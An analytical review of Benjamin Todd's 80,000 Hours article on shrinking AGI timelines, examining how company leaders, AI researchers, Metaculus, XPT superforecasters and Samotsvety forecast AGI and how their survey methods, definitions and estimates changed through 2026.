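# Benjamin Todd's "Shrinking AGI timelines": a 2025 review of expert forecasts

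## What the review says and how it argues

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that would match or beat people at most cognitive work. Forecasts of when it will arrive are called "timelines", and people shorten their timelines when they come to expect AGI sooner. *Shrinking AGI timelines* is a short review of such forecasts, published by 80,000 Hours. Its author, Benjamin Todd, founded the non-profit, which advises people on how to use their careers to tackle large global problems.

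Todd compared forecasts from five groups. Two work in AI, as company leaders or as researchers who publish in the field, and the other three are forecasters. Metaculus is a website that combines many people's forecasts into one. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 gathered superforecasters, people with top records in tournaments on near-term, mostly political, questions. Samotsvety is a small team of highly ranked forecasters who have studied AI closely. Todd concluded that every group had shortened its estimates of the time until AGI in recent years, and that AGI before 2030 was within the range of expert opinion. He found none of the forecasts reliable enough to rule early AGI in or out.

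### Reading a timeline

A timeline should give a probability for each year rather than a single date. A forecaster's 50% year is the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Todd's summary table compares 25% years, which come earlier. A group whose 25% year is 2026 thinks there is a 75% chance that 2026 will end without AGI, so that outcome would not prove the group wrong.

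How far apart the groups look depends on the measure. In the review's original figures, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. The researchers gave a 25% chance by about 2032 and a 50% chance by 2047. The gap is about five years at 25% but sixteen at 50%, because the researchers' probability is spread over a much longer period. A table of the 25% dates suits a reader deciding whether to prepare for early AGI, but it hides much of the disagreement about the later decades.

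Some forecasts also carry a condition. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts put a 25% chance on its happening by 2039 and 50% by 2050. Multiplying through gives roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so the plain 25% year falls a few years after 2039. (The arithmetic is approximate, since medians from separate questions need not fit together.)

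Definitions affect forecasts even more than conditions do. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point to a 69-year gap within a single survey. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that all labour would be automated by 2116. Todd's five groups also use different definitions, so part of the spread between their forecasts comes from the wording of the question.

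### The author, his readers and the versions of the text

Todd studied physics and philosophy, ran 80,000 Hours for ten years, and is now its president. He opens the review by calling himself a non-expert who wishes there were experts to ask, but he writes that there are only "different groups of experts with different weaknesses."

Todd wrote the review to support a longer article, *The case for AGI by 2030*. In comments on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, he described that article as the first chapter of a guide to making AI go well, "aimed at new audiences". He added that, in his experience, nothing makes people take AI risk more seriously than the belief that powerful AI might come soon. In the same thread he disclosed that his investments were already heavily exposed to short timelines. His advocacy and his investments both gave him a reason to favor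 forecasts of early AGI, which is a reason to check his reading of the evidence, though his conclusion is cautious.

The first version, Todd's *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?*, went up on the 80,000 Hours website on 21 March 2025. Todd posted it to his Substack as "Shortening AGI timelines" on 9 April, three days after the longer article. He also posted it to the EA Forum that month and asked for feedback. The website later included a passage, missing from the forum copy, about a forecast from the AI 2027 project. Eli Lifland, one of Samotsvety's leaders, worked on that forecast, which gave roughly a 25% chance that "superhuman coders" would arrive in 2027.

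A later revision changed little besides the Metaculus section. The earlier 80,000 Hours text cited Metaculus forecasts from December 2024 that gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and 50% by 2031, based on over 1,000 responses. The revised text cites forecasts from February 2026 that give 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033, based on nearly 2,000 responses. Todd also added a sentence saying that the forecast dates had moved later in the last year, by two years in each case. He didn't change the three headline conclusions, the caption of the Metaculus chart or the summary table, which still has the Metaculus figure from January 2025.

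| Group and date of forecast | 25% year | Meaning of AGI | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders, January 2025 | 2026 | Unclear | Best view of the next generation of systems | Believers in AI join AI companies, and hype pays |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | About 2032 | AI does every task better than people | Understand the technology | No skill in forecasting; some answers conflict or have already failed |
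| Metaculus forecasters, January 2025 | 2027 | Four-part test that includes robotic manipulation | Skilled at near-term forecasts | Seem unusually interested in AI |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 2047 | Same as Metaculus | Skilled at near-term forecasts | Know less about AI; answered before the boom of 2023 |
| Samotsvety, 2023 | About 2029 | Same as Metaculus | Excellent record, and more knowledge of AI | Lean towards thinking AI is a big deal |

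The review contains two small mismatches. The XPT figure is 2047 in the table and 2048 in the text. The chart caption has the mean Metaculus estimate falling from 50 years to five, while the text before revision put the median at 2031, then six or seven years away. A mean and a median can differ, but Todd does not explain the gap. Neither mismatch affects his conclusions.

### The steps of the argument

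Todd starts from the premise that no group is expert in both AI and long-range forecasting. Company leaders and researchers know the technology but have no particular skill at prediction. Forecasters have that skill, but they earned their records on current events in the near future, and Todd doubts that their skill carries over to a radically new technology decades ahead. The forecasting group Samotsvety comes closest to combining the two kinds of knowledge, but he has the same doubt about its members.

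Todd then points out a known fault in each group. Several of the faults are forms of selection bias, which arises when the people who answer are not typical. Others concern incentives, or forecasts that are already out of date. He thinks company leaders have been too optimistic about the pace of progress and researchers too pessimistic.

Todd uses the claim that every group has shortened its estimates to show which way opinion is moving and to discount the oldest numbers. He expects that the 2023 researchers would have given earlier dates in 2025, and he gives the XPT forecast less weight because it came before ChatGPT.

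Todd gives some weight to all five groups and concludes that experts see AGI before 2030 as a realistic possibility, though many expect it to take much longer. The table supports this modest claim. For three of the five groups, the year by which they give AGI a 25% chance of arriving is before 2030, even if the newer Metaculus figure of 2029 replaces the older one. Two of those three, Metaculus and Samotsvety, still support the claim if the company leaders are excluded.

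But the three groups with earlier forecasts (the company leaders, the Metaculus forecasters and Samotsvety) share a weakness. By Todd's own account, they all consist of people with an unusual interest in AI. Of the two groups with later forecasts, he says the researchers have less selection bias and the XPT superforecasters know little about AI. In 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, the current version of the longer article, Todd reads the pattern as a sign that the people who know most about the technology have the shortest timelines. It could equally be that people who already expect AGI soon are more likely to learn about it. Five groups are too few to tell which explanation is right, but Todd's conclusion is modest enough to hold under either.

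### Why Todd prefers to reason from the drivers of progress

At the end of the review, Todd says he mostly prefers to think about AGI timelines "bottom up", and he does not base his own view on the survey of experts. In the longer article, he asks what has made AI improve, whether those causes can continue, and where they lead if they do.

He names four drivers:

- larger training runs for the base model, which learns from huge amounts of data;
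- reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers and so teaches it to reason;
- more computing time for each question;
- software that gives the model tools and a memory, so that it can work through long tasks as an agent.

All four depend on computing power and better algorithms. Todd estimates that each year the computing power used to train leading models has grown more than fourfold, and better algorithms have made each unit of it about three times as effective. Together, these amount to a twelvefold yearly increase in effective computing power.

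Growth at that pace needs ever more money, chips, electricity and researchers. Todd expects it to last until at least 2028 and then run into limits. For example, if the makers of chip-manufacturing equipment cannot expand fast enough, the computing power available for training might grow by only about 50% a year. So he thinks the chance of AGI in a given year is highest while these inputs are growing fastest, and falls if AGI has not arrived by about 2028–2032. One advantage of his method is that it can show this rise and fall, which a table of the years by which forecasts reach a 25% chance of AGI cannot.

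In spring 2025 Todd gave roughly even odds to a fast scenario and a slow one. In the October 2026 update, assuming no major pause, he gives 40% to transformative AI within the next few years, 30% to a slower path that still gets there before 2036, and 30% to everything else. He warns that these figures can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

Growth in the inputs can be measured, but nobody knows how much more is needed for AGI, and Todd concedes that AI might stay poor at long, ill-defined work whose results are hard to check. One of his own forecasts shows how rough such projections are. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Models had saturated it by September 2026. In that case he underestimated the pace of progress, as he says the surveyed researchers had before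 him.

### Did every group shorten its estimates?

Sarma and colleagues cite Todd's review, alongside the researcher survey itself, for the claim that experts' expectations have shifted markedly towards earlier dates. But showing that a group has shortened its estimates requires at least two measurements of that group, and the review does not provide them in every case.

The evidence that forecasts have shortened is good for the researchers. Surveys in 2022 and 2023 asked about the same milestone, and the year by which respondents gave it a 50% chance moved 13 years earlier. Metaculus has a long series of forecasts, and its median was 50 years away as recently as 2020. Todd says Samotsvety's 2023 forecast put AGI considerably earlier than its 2022 forecasts did, but he doesn't give the older number. He says only that the company leaders "appear to have recently shortened their estimates",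 again without an earlier figure. The longer article gives one for Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who thought in autumn 2024 that AGI might be ten years off and by January 2025 had cut that to between three and five years.

The review has only one measurement for the XPT superforecasters, so it cannot show whether their estimates changed. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* explains that there is no second measurement because the forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022. Todd's remark that ChatGPT later caused many people to shorten their estimates is about other people. It may well be true of these superforecasters too, but he inferred that from the other groups. A more accurate headline would be "Four of the five groups shortened, two of them by amounts the review states".

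Metaculus raises a different difficulty, because whether its forecast shortened depends on the starting point. The forecast date came forward by decades between 2020 and early 2026, but moved back by two years between December 2024 and February 2026. Part of any change measured in "years away" is also due to time passing. If an estimate falls from 50 years to five over four years, the forecast date has come forward by only 41 years. Similarly, the recent two-year delay took place over 14 months, so the expected wait grew by only about ten months. The phrase "in recent years" is loose enough to cover all these changes, and in the October 2026 update of the longer article Todd repeats that every group has shortened its estimates dramatically over the last few years. A reader could easily take that to mean that the estimates were still falling throughout, but in 2025 many were not.

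FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks named forecasters who have each published at least two dated estimates. Most of them moved their estimates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, several moved theirs later, including Lifland and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and only Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who updated their estimate moved it earlier.

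Following individuals also avoids a problem with group forecasts. The forum post *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* points out that a group's forecast can change because different people are answering, even if nobody has changed their mind. The number of responses behind the Metaculus forecast nearly doubled between the two versions of Todd's review, so new respondents may account for some of the forecast's two-year slip.

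## The AI experts: company leaders and published researchers

### What the company leaders said

In his review for 80,000 Hours, Todd summarizes the AGI forecasts of his first group, the leaders of AI companies, as "2–5 years". He drew this range from their interviews and essays, not from a survey. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Bloomberg in 2025 that AGI would "probably get developed" before Donald Trump's presidential term ends in January 2029, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis estimated three to five years, which means 2028–2030.

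Of the five dates in Todd's table, 2026 has the weakest basis. Todd does not explain how he got from the leaders' remarks to a 25% chance of AGI by 2026. Two years from January 2025 is January 2027, so he may have taken the near end of his range as the point where the probability reaches 25%. But none of the three remarks includes a 25% estimate. Altman's "probably" implies more than 50% by January 2029 but gives no probability for earlier years. Amodei gave 2026 as the earliest date he thought plausible, which could mean a chance of 5% or of 30%. People still talk about AGI in this way. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November 2026 that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, and no one can work out a probability from that.

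Todd notes that company leaders see new systems early, but that they are subject to selection bias and have reasons to hype. He says they have been "among the most right about recent progress" but are too optimistic. Both claims can be true if other groups erred further in the opposite direction, but Todd does not score anyone's past forecasts, so the reader has to take both on trust. He concludes that progress will probably be slower than the leaders expect, "but maybe only by a few years".

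*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports an autumn 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff and a sample of US adults. In it, 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

Better information and selection bias could both explain that gap. Staff may expect more from AI because they have seen it do more. Of the staff, 59% said that AI cuts the time for a well-suited task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. Alternatively, people who expect a lot from AI may choose to work at Anthropic and then judge its products favorably. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also covers employees in general, who may not share their chief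 executive's predicted dates.

The year 2026 is almost over, but it is a weak test of the leaders' forecasts. Suppose a leader gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and a sceptic gave it 5%. If it doesn't arrive, an observer who began by trusting them equally should favour the sceptic by only 56% to 44%, because the leader gave that outcome 75% and the sceptic 95%. The start of 2030, when Todd's range runs out, will be a much better test if nobody moves the dates before then (a commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* suspects that chief executives do). Even then, people may disagree about whether the forecast came true, because the leaders' definition of AGI is unclear.

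### How AI Impacts surveyed the researchers

The published researchers' forecast is based on far better data, from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran that October. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the team collected the names of everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals. They emailed about 18,500 people at working addresses and offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 (15%) responded.

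AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents one of two questions about human-level AI. One group of 1,714 people gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". (Todd's paraphrase, "better or more cheaply", sets an easier standard.) Another 774 people gave dates for "full automation of labor" (FAOL), the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts told both groups to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror.

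A second random split concerned the form of the answer. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and estimated how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half received fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and estimated the probability for each. This changed the results a great deal. The first group gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, and the second within 34. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they weight them equally.

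The researchers fitted a smooth curve that rises over time (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers, then averaged everyone's curves year by year. The published forecast is therefore a mean, although Todd calls it a median.

In the 2023 survey, the averaged forecast gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. That 50% date is 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, whereas between 2016 and 2022 it had moved only from 2061 to 2060. The 2023 forecast gives FAOL a 10% chance by 2037 but doesn't reach 50% until 2116, compared with 2164 in the 2022 survey.

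AI Impacts has defended these methods against critics. In its October 2025 *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, notes that a comparable survey of AI researchers had a response rate of only 4%. AI Impacts showed each question to a random share of respondents, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Grace explains this to correct a common misreading, that most people skipped the harder questions.

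The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting people with strong views. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may still over-represent optimists about the field. Grace and colleagues' checks on non-respondents suggest that this is a small problem here, and one known bias would push the forecasts later. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond than average, and those who did respond expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. People working in industry responded at 61% of the average rate. Todd seems right that this group has less selection bias than the others.

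Grace's defence covers who answered and how AI Impacts asked them, but not the accuracy of their forecasts. The first limitation she lists is that experts' predictions are "inconsistent and unreliable".

### The gap between tasks and occupations

Todd makes the same complaint. He argues that the two dates, which are 69 years apart, should nearly coincide, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

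Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent contradicted themselves. But because AI Impacts chose at random who answered which question, the two groups should have held much the same opinions, and nearly all of the gap must come from the difference between the questions.

Todd says respondents may have pictured a world where AI is better at everything but people keep a few jobs, such as the priesthood, or they may not have thought carefully. The first explanation works only if they ignored the instruction to disregard any advantage of simply being human. Grace and colleagues suggest other explanations. Only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about FAOL first had to consider four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then name a job they expected to be among the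 last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. They may also have had physical work more in mind.

Some other answers support the idea that concrete examples lead to later dates. Todd reports that the median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2043, while the median among those asked directly about HLMI was 30% for the same year. HLMI cannot be the more likely of the two, because it would have to master AI research as well as every other task. Similarly, the average forecast had AI solving a famous open mathematics problem in 2050, three years after machines were supposed to be better than people at every task. When people considered one difficult job, they seem to have noticed obstacles that they overlooked when they considered all tasks at once.

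Todd adds that the researchers saw about a 50% chance of an "intelligence explosion" after HLMI, which makes a further wait of 69 years even stranger. His figure comes from a question about whether the argument for such an explosion is broadly correct. When AI Impacts asked directly about a dramatic speed-up in technological progress, for example by a factor of ten, the median answer was a 20% chance within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty. The 80% figure supports Todd's case better, because if progress is likely to become that fast within thirty years, it is hard to see why some occupations would take seventy to automate.

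### A different analysis of the same answers

Todd illustrates the gap with a 20% chance of FAOL by 2079, but he gives no source for that date and it does not match the published method. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reran the original analysis and found that it reaches 20% in 2051. Todd may have used a version that follows the median respondent, which produces later dates at low probabilities. The raw answers make this plausible, because among people who gave dates for FAOL, the median was 2063 for a 10% chance and 2093 for a 50% chance. If he did, he compared a median for occupations with a mean for tasks, which exaggerates the difference. The published method gives a 20% chance by 2031 for tasks and by 2051 for occupations, a gap of only twenty years.

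To get a single headline result, Adamczewski pooled the answers about HLMI and FAOL, which he regards as two wordings of one question, and gave each wording equal weight. He also replaced the mean with the median. Suppose three people give chances of 0%, 5% and 70% for a certain year. The mean is 25%, because one confident person pulls it up, while the median is 5%. For years early in the century, many survey answers are low and a few are high, so the median is below the mean. For later years, the median is above the mean because a minority of doubters pull the mean down. Adamczewski also used curves that pass exactly through each person's three points, but that made little difference.

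| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks (HLMI), mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations (FAOL), mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both wordings combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun gives 2110 for the 50% date of FAOL, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The date of "about 2032" in Todd's summary table is a fair reading of the first row. A straight line between the 20% and 50% points crosses 25% in late 2033, but the real curve rises faster at the start, so it crosses earlier. The same calculation on the combined row gives about 2052. Using that row would therefore move the researchers' 25% year by two decades with no change in anyone's answers, and the group would drop from fourth place in Todd's table to last, behind the XPT superforecasters.

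That does not make 2052 the correct figure. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that combining the two wordings is an improvement, and "very low" confidence in the switch to the median. Combining them also assumes that respondents had the same event in mind, which is in doubt. Still, he has a good reason for wanting both in the headline. Of the twenty articles he looked at that cite the 2023 results, six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both the HLMI and FAOL dates, and the rest gave neither. Todd mentions both dates in his text but includes only the earlier one in his table. A range from the early 2030s to the early 2050s would have been more faithful to the survey. AI Impacts endorsed the new analysis in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and, according to Adamczewski, plans to use his code for later surveys.

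Todd also shows how much the researchers disagree, which can't be seen from a single date. A quarter of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. For the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100, many gave a probability close to 0%, many others gave one close to 100%, and few were in between.

Todd's main conclusion from the survey depends more on this spread than on the average. He writes that a significant fraction of researchers saw something like AGI as a realistic near-term possibility, and he compares the situation to an aeroplane that 30% of experts expect to explode. The raw answers support him, though the fraction is smaller than in his analogy. Among those who gave probabilities for HLMI, about 15% put the chance of it arriving within ten years at 50% or more, and the median answer was 10%.

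### Were the researchers too pessimistic?

By "too pessimistic" Todd means that the researchers' dates were too late. His example is simple computer code. The task was to write concise, readable Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list, from a specification and a few examples. In 2022 the researchers expected AI to manage this in about 2027, and a year later they said 2025. Todd thinks AI could perhaps do it in 2023 and certainly by 2024. AI Impacts counted a task as feasible once a leading lab could achieve it within a year if it chose to, so by that definition the task probably became feasible even earlier.

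The forecast for this task was wrong, but it is only one of 39 tasks, and the method makes such errors likely. AI Impacts kept old tasks on the list even if AI might already have achieved them. The fitted curves start at the survey date, so a task that AI had already mastered would still get a future date.

Results for the whole list are more mixed. After the release of ChatGPT, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the milestones from the 2016 survey and judged the experts' forecasts "just right". In the October 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare 18 of those tasks across surveys. For 15 of them, researchers in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than researchers had in 2016. If the 2016 dates were about right, many of the newer ones were too late, so "too pessimistic" fits the recent surveys better than the whole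 series.

Todd also writes that most of the task estimates fell significantly between 2022 and 2023. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was one year. According to the preprint's appendix, the change was statistically significant at the 5% level for only seven tasks. The 13-year shift in HLMI was much larger than the changes in researchers' estimates for most of these tasks would suggest.

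The forecast for mathematics was a more striking miss. Grace and colleagues asked when AI could be given a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and "solve one without more input from humans". The average forecast gave a 50% chance by 2050, 27 years away and later than for any other task they asked about. An AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in November 2026.

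Whether that proof meets the milestone depends on how much the people involved contributed after setting the problem. If mathematicians guided the AI along the way, the proof would not meet it. But any long-standing problem from a list like the Millennium Prize problems would count, and 2050 now looks far too late on any reading. The Riemann proof does satisfy the looser question put to experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which also counted substantial help from AI. Their median answer was a 60% chance by 2040, 14 years after the proof.

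The same panel made a similar error about programming. Its median expert expected AI to score 14% on a set of very hard coding problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

These examples all come from code and mathematics, where AI has advanced fastest. HLMI requires AI to do every task, including physical ones such as wiring a new house, which the researchers in 2023 expected to be 17 years away. Since HLMI arrives only when AI can do the last of these tasks, an error of 24 years about mathematics does not justify making the HLMI date 24 years earlier. The error is still good reason to bring dates closer for kinds of AGI that need no robotics, such as a system that can do most remote work or research.

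AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, so it can check at least part of Todd's guess that the researchers would have given earlier dates by 2025. In October 2025 Grace wrote that the results were "coming soon", but they were not in the AI Impacts blog's list of posts in January 2026. The 2023 answers are the latest AI Impacts has published from the series, and they predate AI models that can reason through long problems.

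## The forecasters: Metaculus, superforecasters and Samotsvety

Todd's summary table for 80,000 Hours gives the same definition of AGI for the forecasts of Metaculus, the XPT superforecasters and Samotsvety, but only Metaculus used that definition. The forecasts also date from three different years.

### The Metaculus question

In Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), forecasters give a date for the first public announcement of a single AI system that can do four things:

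- pass a two-hour Turing test, by convincing judges in conversation that it is human;
- assemble a model car from written instructions, using robotic hardware;
- answer questions at a high level across many fields;
- solve programming problems of the kind that employers set in job interviews.

The Turing test is "adversarial", meaning the judges try to expose the machine. They can send it images and audio as well as text, according to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the play-money betting site Manifold. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the system must also be able to explain its actions.

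Todd thinks this definition is too strict in one way and too lax in another. It includes robotics, which lags behind other kinds of AI, so a system that could do most remote work might still fail to meet it. But none of its four conditions involves long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could meet them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The first fault makes the forecast too late as a guide to when AI will be able to do remote work, the second makes it too early, and no one knows which error is larger.

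Events in 2026 are relevant to both complaints. In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, a famous puzzle in mathematics, while Metaculus forecasters still thought the site's AGI milestone was years away. In mathematics, at least, AI had new ideas before it could meet the Metaculus conditions. AI has been less successful with long projects. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes a café in Stockholm run by an AI manager. The manager hired two baristas and dealt with Swedish bureaucracy, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a café that cannot cook them, and the bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

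Metaculus also has a question about "weakly general" AI, with easier conditions. In a listing from after mid-May 2026, the median forecast was September 2027 for the weak version and November 2030 for the full one, with nearly 2,000 forecasters on each question. Changing the definition therefore moves the date by about three years.

### How the Metaculus forecast moved

The median forecast on the full question was about 50 years away in 2020. By 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, it was 2040. The Decoder later reported a median of October 2031, compared with mid-2057 a year earlier. Since then the forecast has moved by smaller amounts in both directions.

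| Date of forecast | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| About December 2024 | July 2027 | January 2032 | April 2043 |
| About February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
| February 2026 | 2029 | 2033 | Not given by Todd |
| After mid-May 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |

Todd gives 2031 as the Metaculus median for December 2024, while a copy of the page from about that time shows 1 January 2032. The forecast changes from day to day, so the two figures were probably recorded at slightly different times.

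The median rose by about three years between its low point in early 2025 and February 2026, one year more than Todd says. In the later listing it has fallen most of the way back, so Todd's revised text is now out of date too. The latest 25% date is March 2028, between the 2027 in his table and the 2029 in his text.

### Why timelines lengthened in 2025 and shortened in 2026

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, tried to explain both swings in two episodes. The episodes describe the mood among people who follow AI closely rather than surveying Metaculus forecasters, so they can only suggest why those forecasters' numbers moved.

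The first account, from Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026), starts with the reasoning models that OpenAI released in late 2024. OpenAI had trained them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and code. Enthusiasts hoped that the skill would carry over to messier work, such as booking a flight or organising an event, but during 2025 it became clear that it mostly did not.

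Wiblin also gave two reasons to doubt that the pace could last. First, he said that more than two-thirds of the improvement came from giving models longer to think about each question, and that the world did not have enough chips to multiply thinking time by another ten or a hundred. Second, the training was inefficient, because a model might produce hundreds of pages of reasoning and learn only whether its final answer was right. Toby Ord, a researcher whose analysis Wiblin relied on, estimated that this kind of training might use computing power only a millionth as efficiently as the older method of learning to predict the next word.

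Older doubts also got more attention. AI did far more in demonstrations than in most workplaces, and it did not learn on the job as a new employee does. Wiblin was not confident in his explanation, because AI companies had repeatedly found something new to scale up when one method stopped producing gains.

He recorded that episode in January 2026, and in July he called it perhaps the worst-timed thing he had ever published. Programmers had found in December that agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could finish substantial projects alone, about a year earlier than he would have guessed. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had grown at an annual rate of 700% over six months, and Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its own research.

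Wiblin also withdrew one of his main reasons for expecting a slowdown, six months after he had given it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found that the cost of getting AI to complete a task stayed at about 3% of the cost of a human doing it, even as the tasks got longer. Models were thinking for longer mainly because people gave them bigger tasks.

His own timeline shortened by about a year, which he thought was typical. The Metaculus median moved further, from November 2033 in January to November 2030 in the later listing. Wiblin still thinks there is a real chance of a slower path lasting until the mid-2030s. No one knows how many skills AI needs before it can improve itself without people, or whether current methods can teach it original insight. A shortage of computing power might hold back research even after AI has automated it. It is also still unclear how far training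 on checkable problems helps with messy ones, which was the question behind the pessimism of 2025.

### The XPT superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT over four months in 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The superforecasters had earned their track records in tournaments held by the Good Judgment Project. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, participants discussed their forecasts in teams and could win prizes for explaining their reasoning well in writing. Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2060, so the institute used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

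Todd's figure comes from about 33 superforecasters who gave dates for "advanced AI", defined as a system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. The first three conditions resemble those of Metaculus, but Metaculus has a robotics task instead of the game. Todd is therefore wrong to call the definitions the same, and doing so hides some of the disagreement. When the XPT closed, before ChatGPT's release, the Metaculus median for the harder milestone was 2040, twenty years earlier than the superforecasters' median of 2060 for the easier one.

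The superforecasters estimated when advanced AI would have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of existing, and their median years were 2035, 2060 and 2120. Todd doesn't explain how he got his 25% year, 2047, from these. A straight line between the first two points reaches 25% in 2046, so he or someone else probably interpolated.

Other questions about AI produced very different answers from superforecasters:

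| Event | Superforecasters' median answer | Rough 25% year |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI exists | 50% by 2060 | 2046 |
| Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about superintelligence, affirms that AGI exists | 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 | 2054 |
| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or transforms the world as much | 13% by 2070 | After 2070 |
| World output in one year is over 15% above its previous peak | 3.8% by 2070 | After 2070 |

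The last two answers come from a survey that the institute ran after the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023. The 78 superforecasters surveyed did not work in teams and received no reward for accuracy. Some of their answers conflict. They gave the jump in world output a 3.8% chance by 2070 but only a 3% chance by 2100. About 38% agreed that AGI would arise within fifty years, but only about 26% gave it at least a 50% chance by 2070.

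Todd chose the question with the earliest answer. The choice is reasonable because that question is the closest to the Metaculus one, but with another question, the superforecasters' row in his table could have had a date after 2070.

Todd also discounts this group because, he says, its predictions about the growth of computing power used in training have already turned out to be false. In a reply to a comment on *The case for AGI by 2030*, he called them "very wrong". He gives no figures in either place. The institute put some of the superforecasters' predictions into Ajeya Cotra's model of when the computing power needed to train transformative AI would be attainable. The model then gave a chance of about 3% by 2030, compared with Cotra's own 8%, and about 20% by 2050, compared with her 46%. The superforecasters were evidently more cautious than Cotra, but this does not show that they were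 wrong.

Todd may well be right. Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters were among those who most underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. But that comparison uses later forecasts about other things, so it does not settle the claim about computing power. The XPT forecast's age is a better-documented reason to give it less weight.

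### Samotsvety and the later forecasts of Eli Lifland

In a review of timeline forecasts, Epoch AI, a research group, rated Samotsvety's the best of those based on judgement.

Todd reports that in 2023 Samotsvety gave about a 28% chance of AGI by 2030, and he infers a 25% chance by 2029. The institute's account of the XPT lists a slightly higher Samotsvety forecast from January 2023, with a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The two sources may average the members' answers differently, but the year by which the chance reaches 25% would hardly change.

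A bigger problem is that the three groups defined AGI differently, so they were forecasting different events. Samotsvety forecast when someone would develop a system able to pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% who can consult experts. This test requires a more demanding conversation than the Metaculus question does, but the system does not have to build anything.

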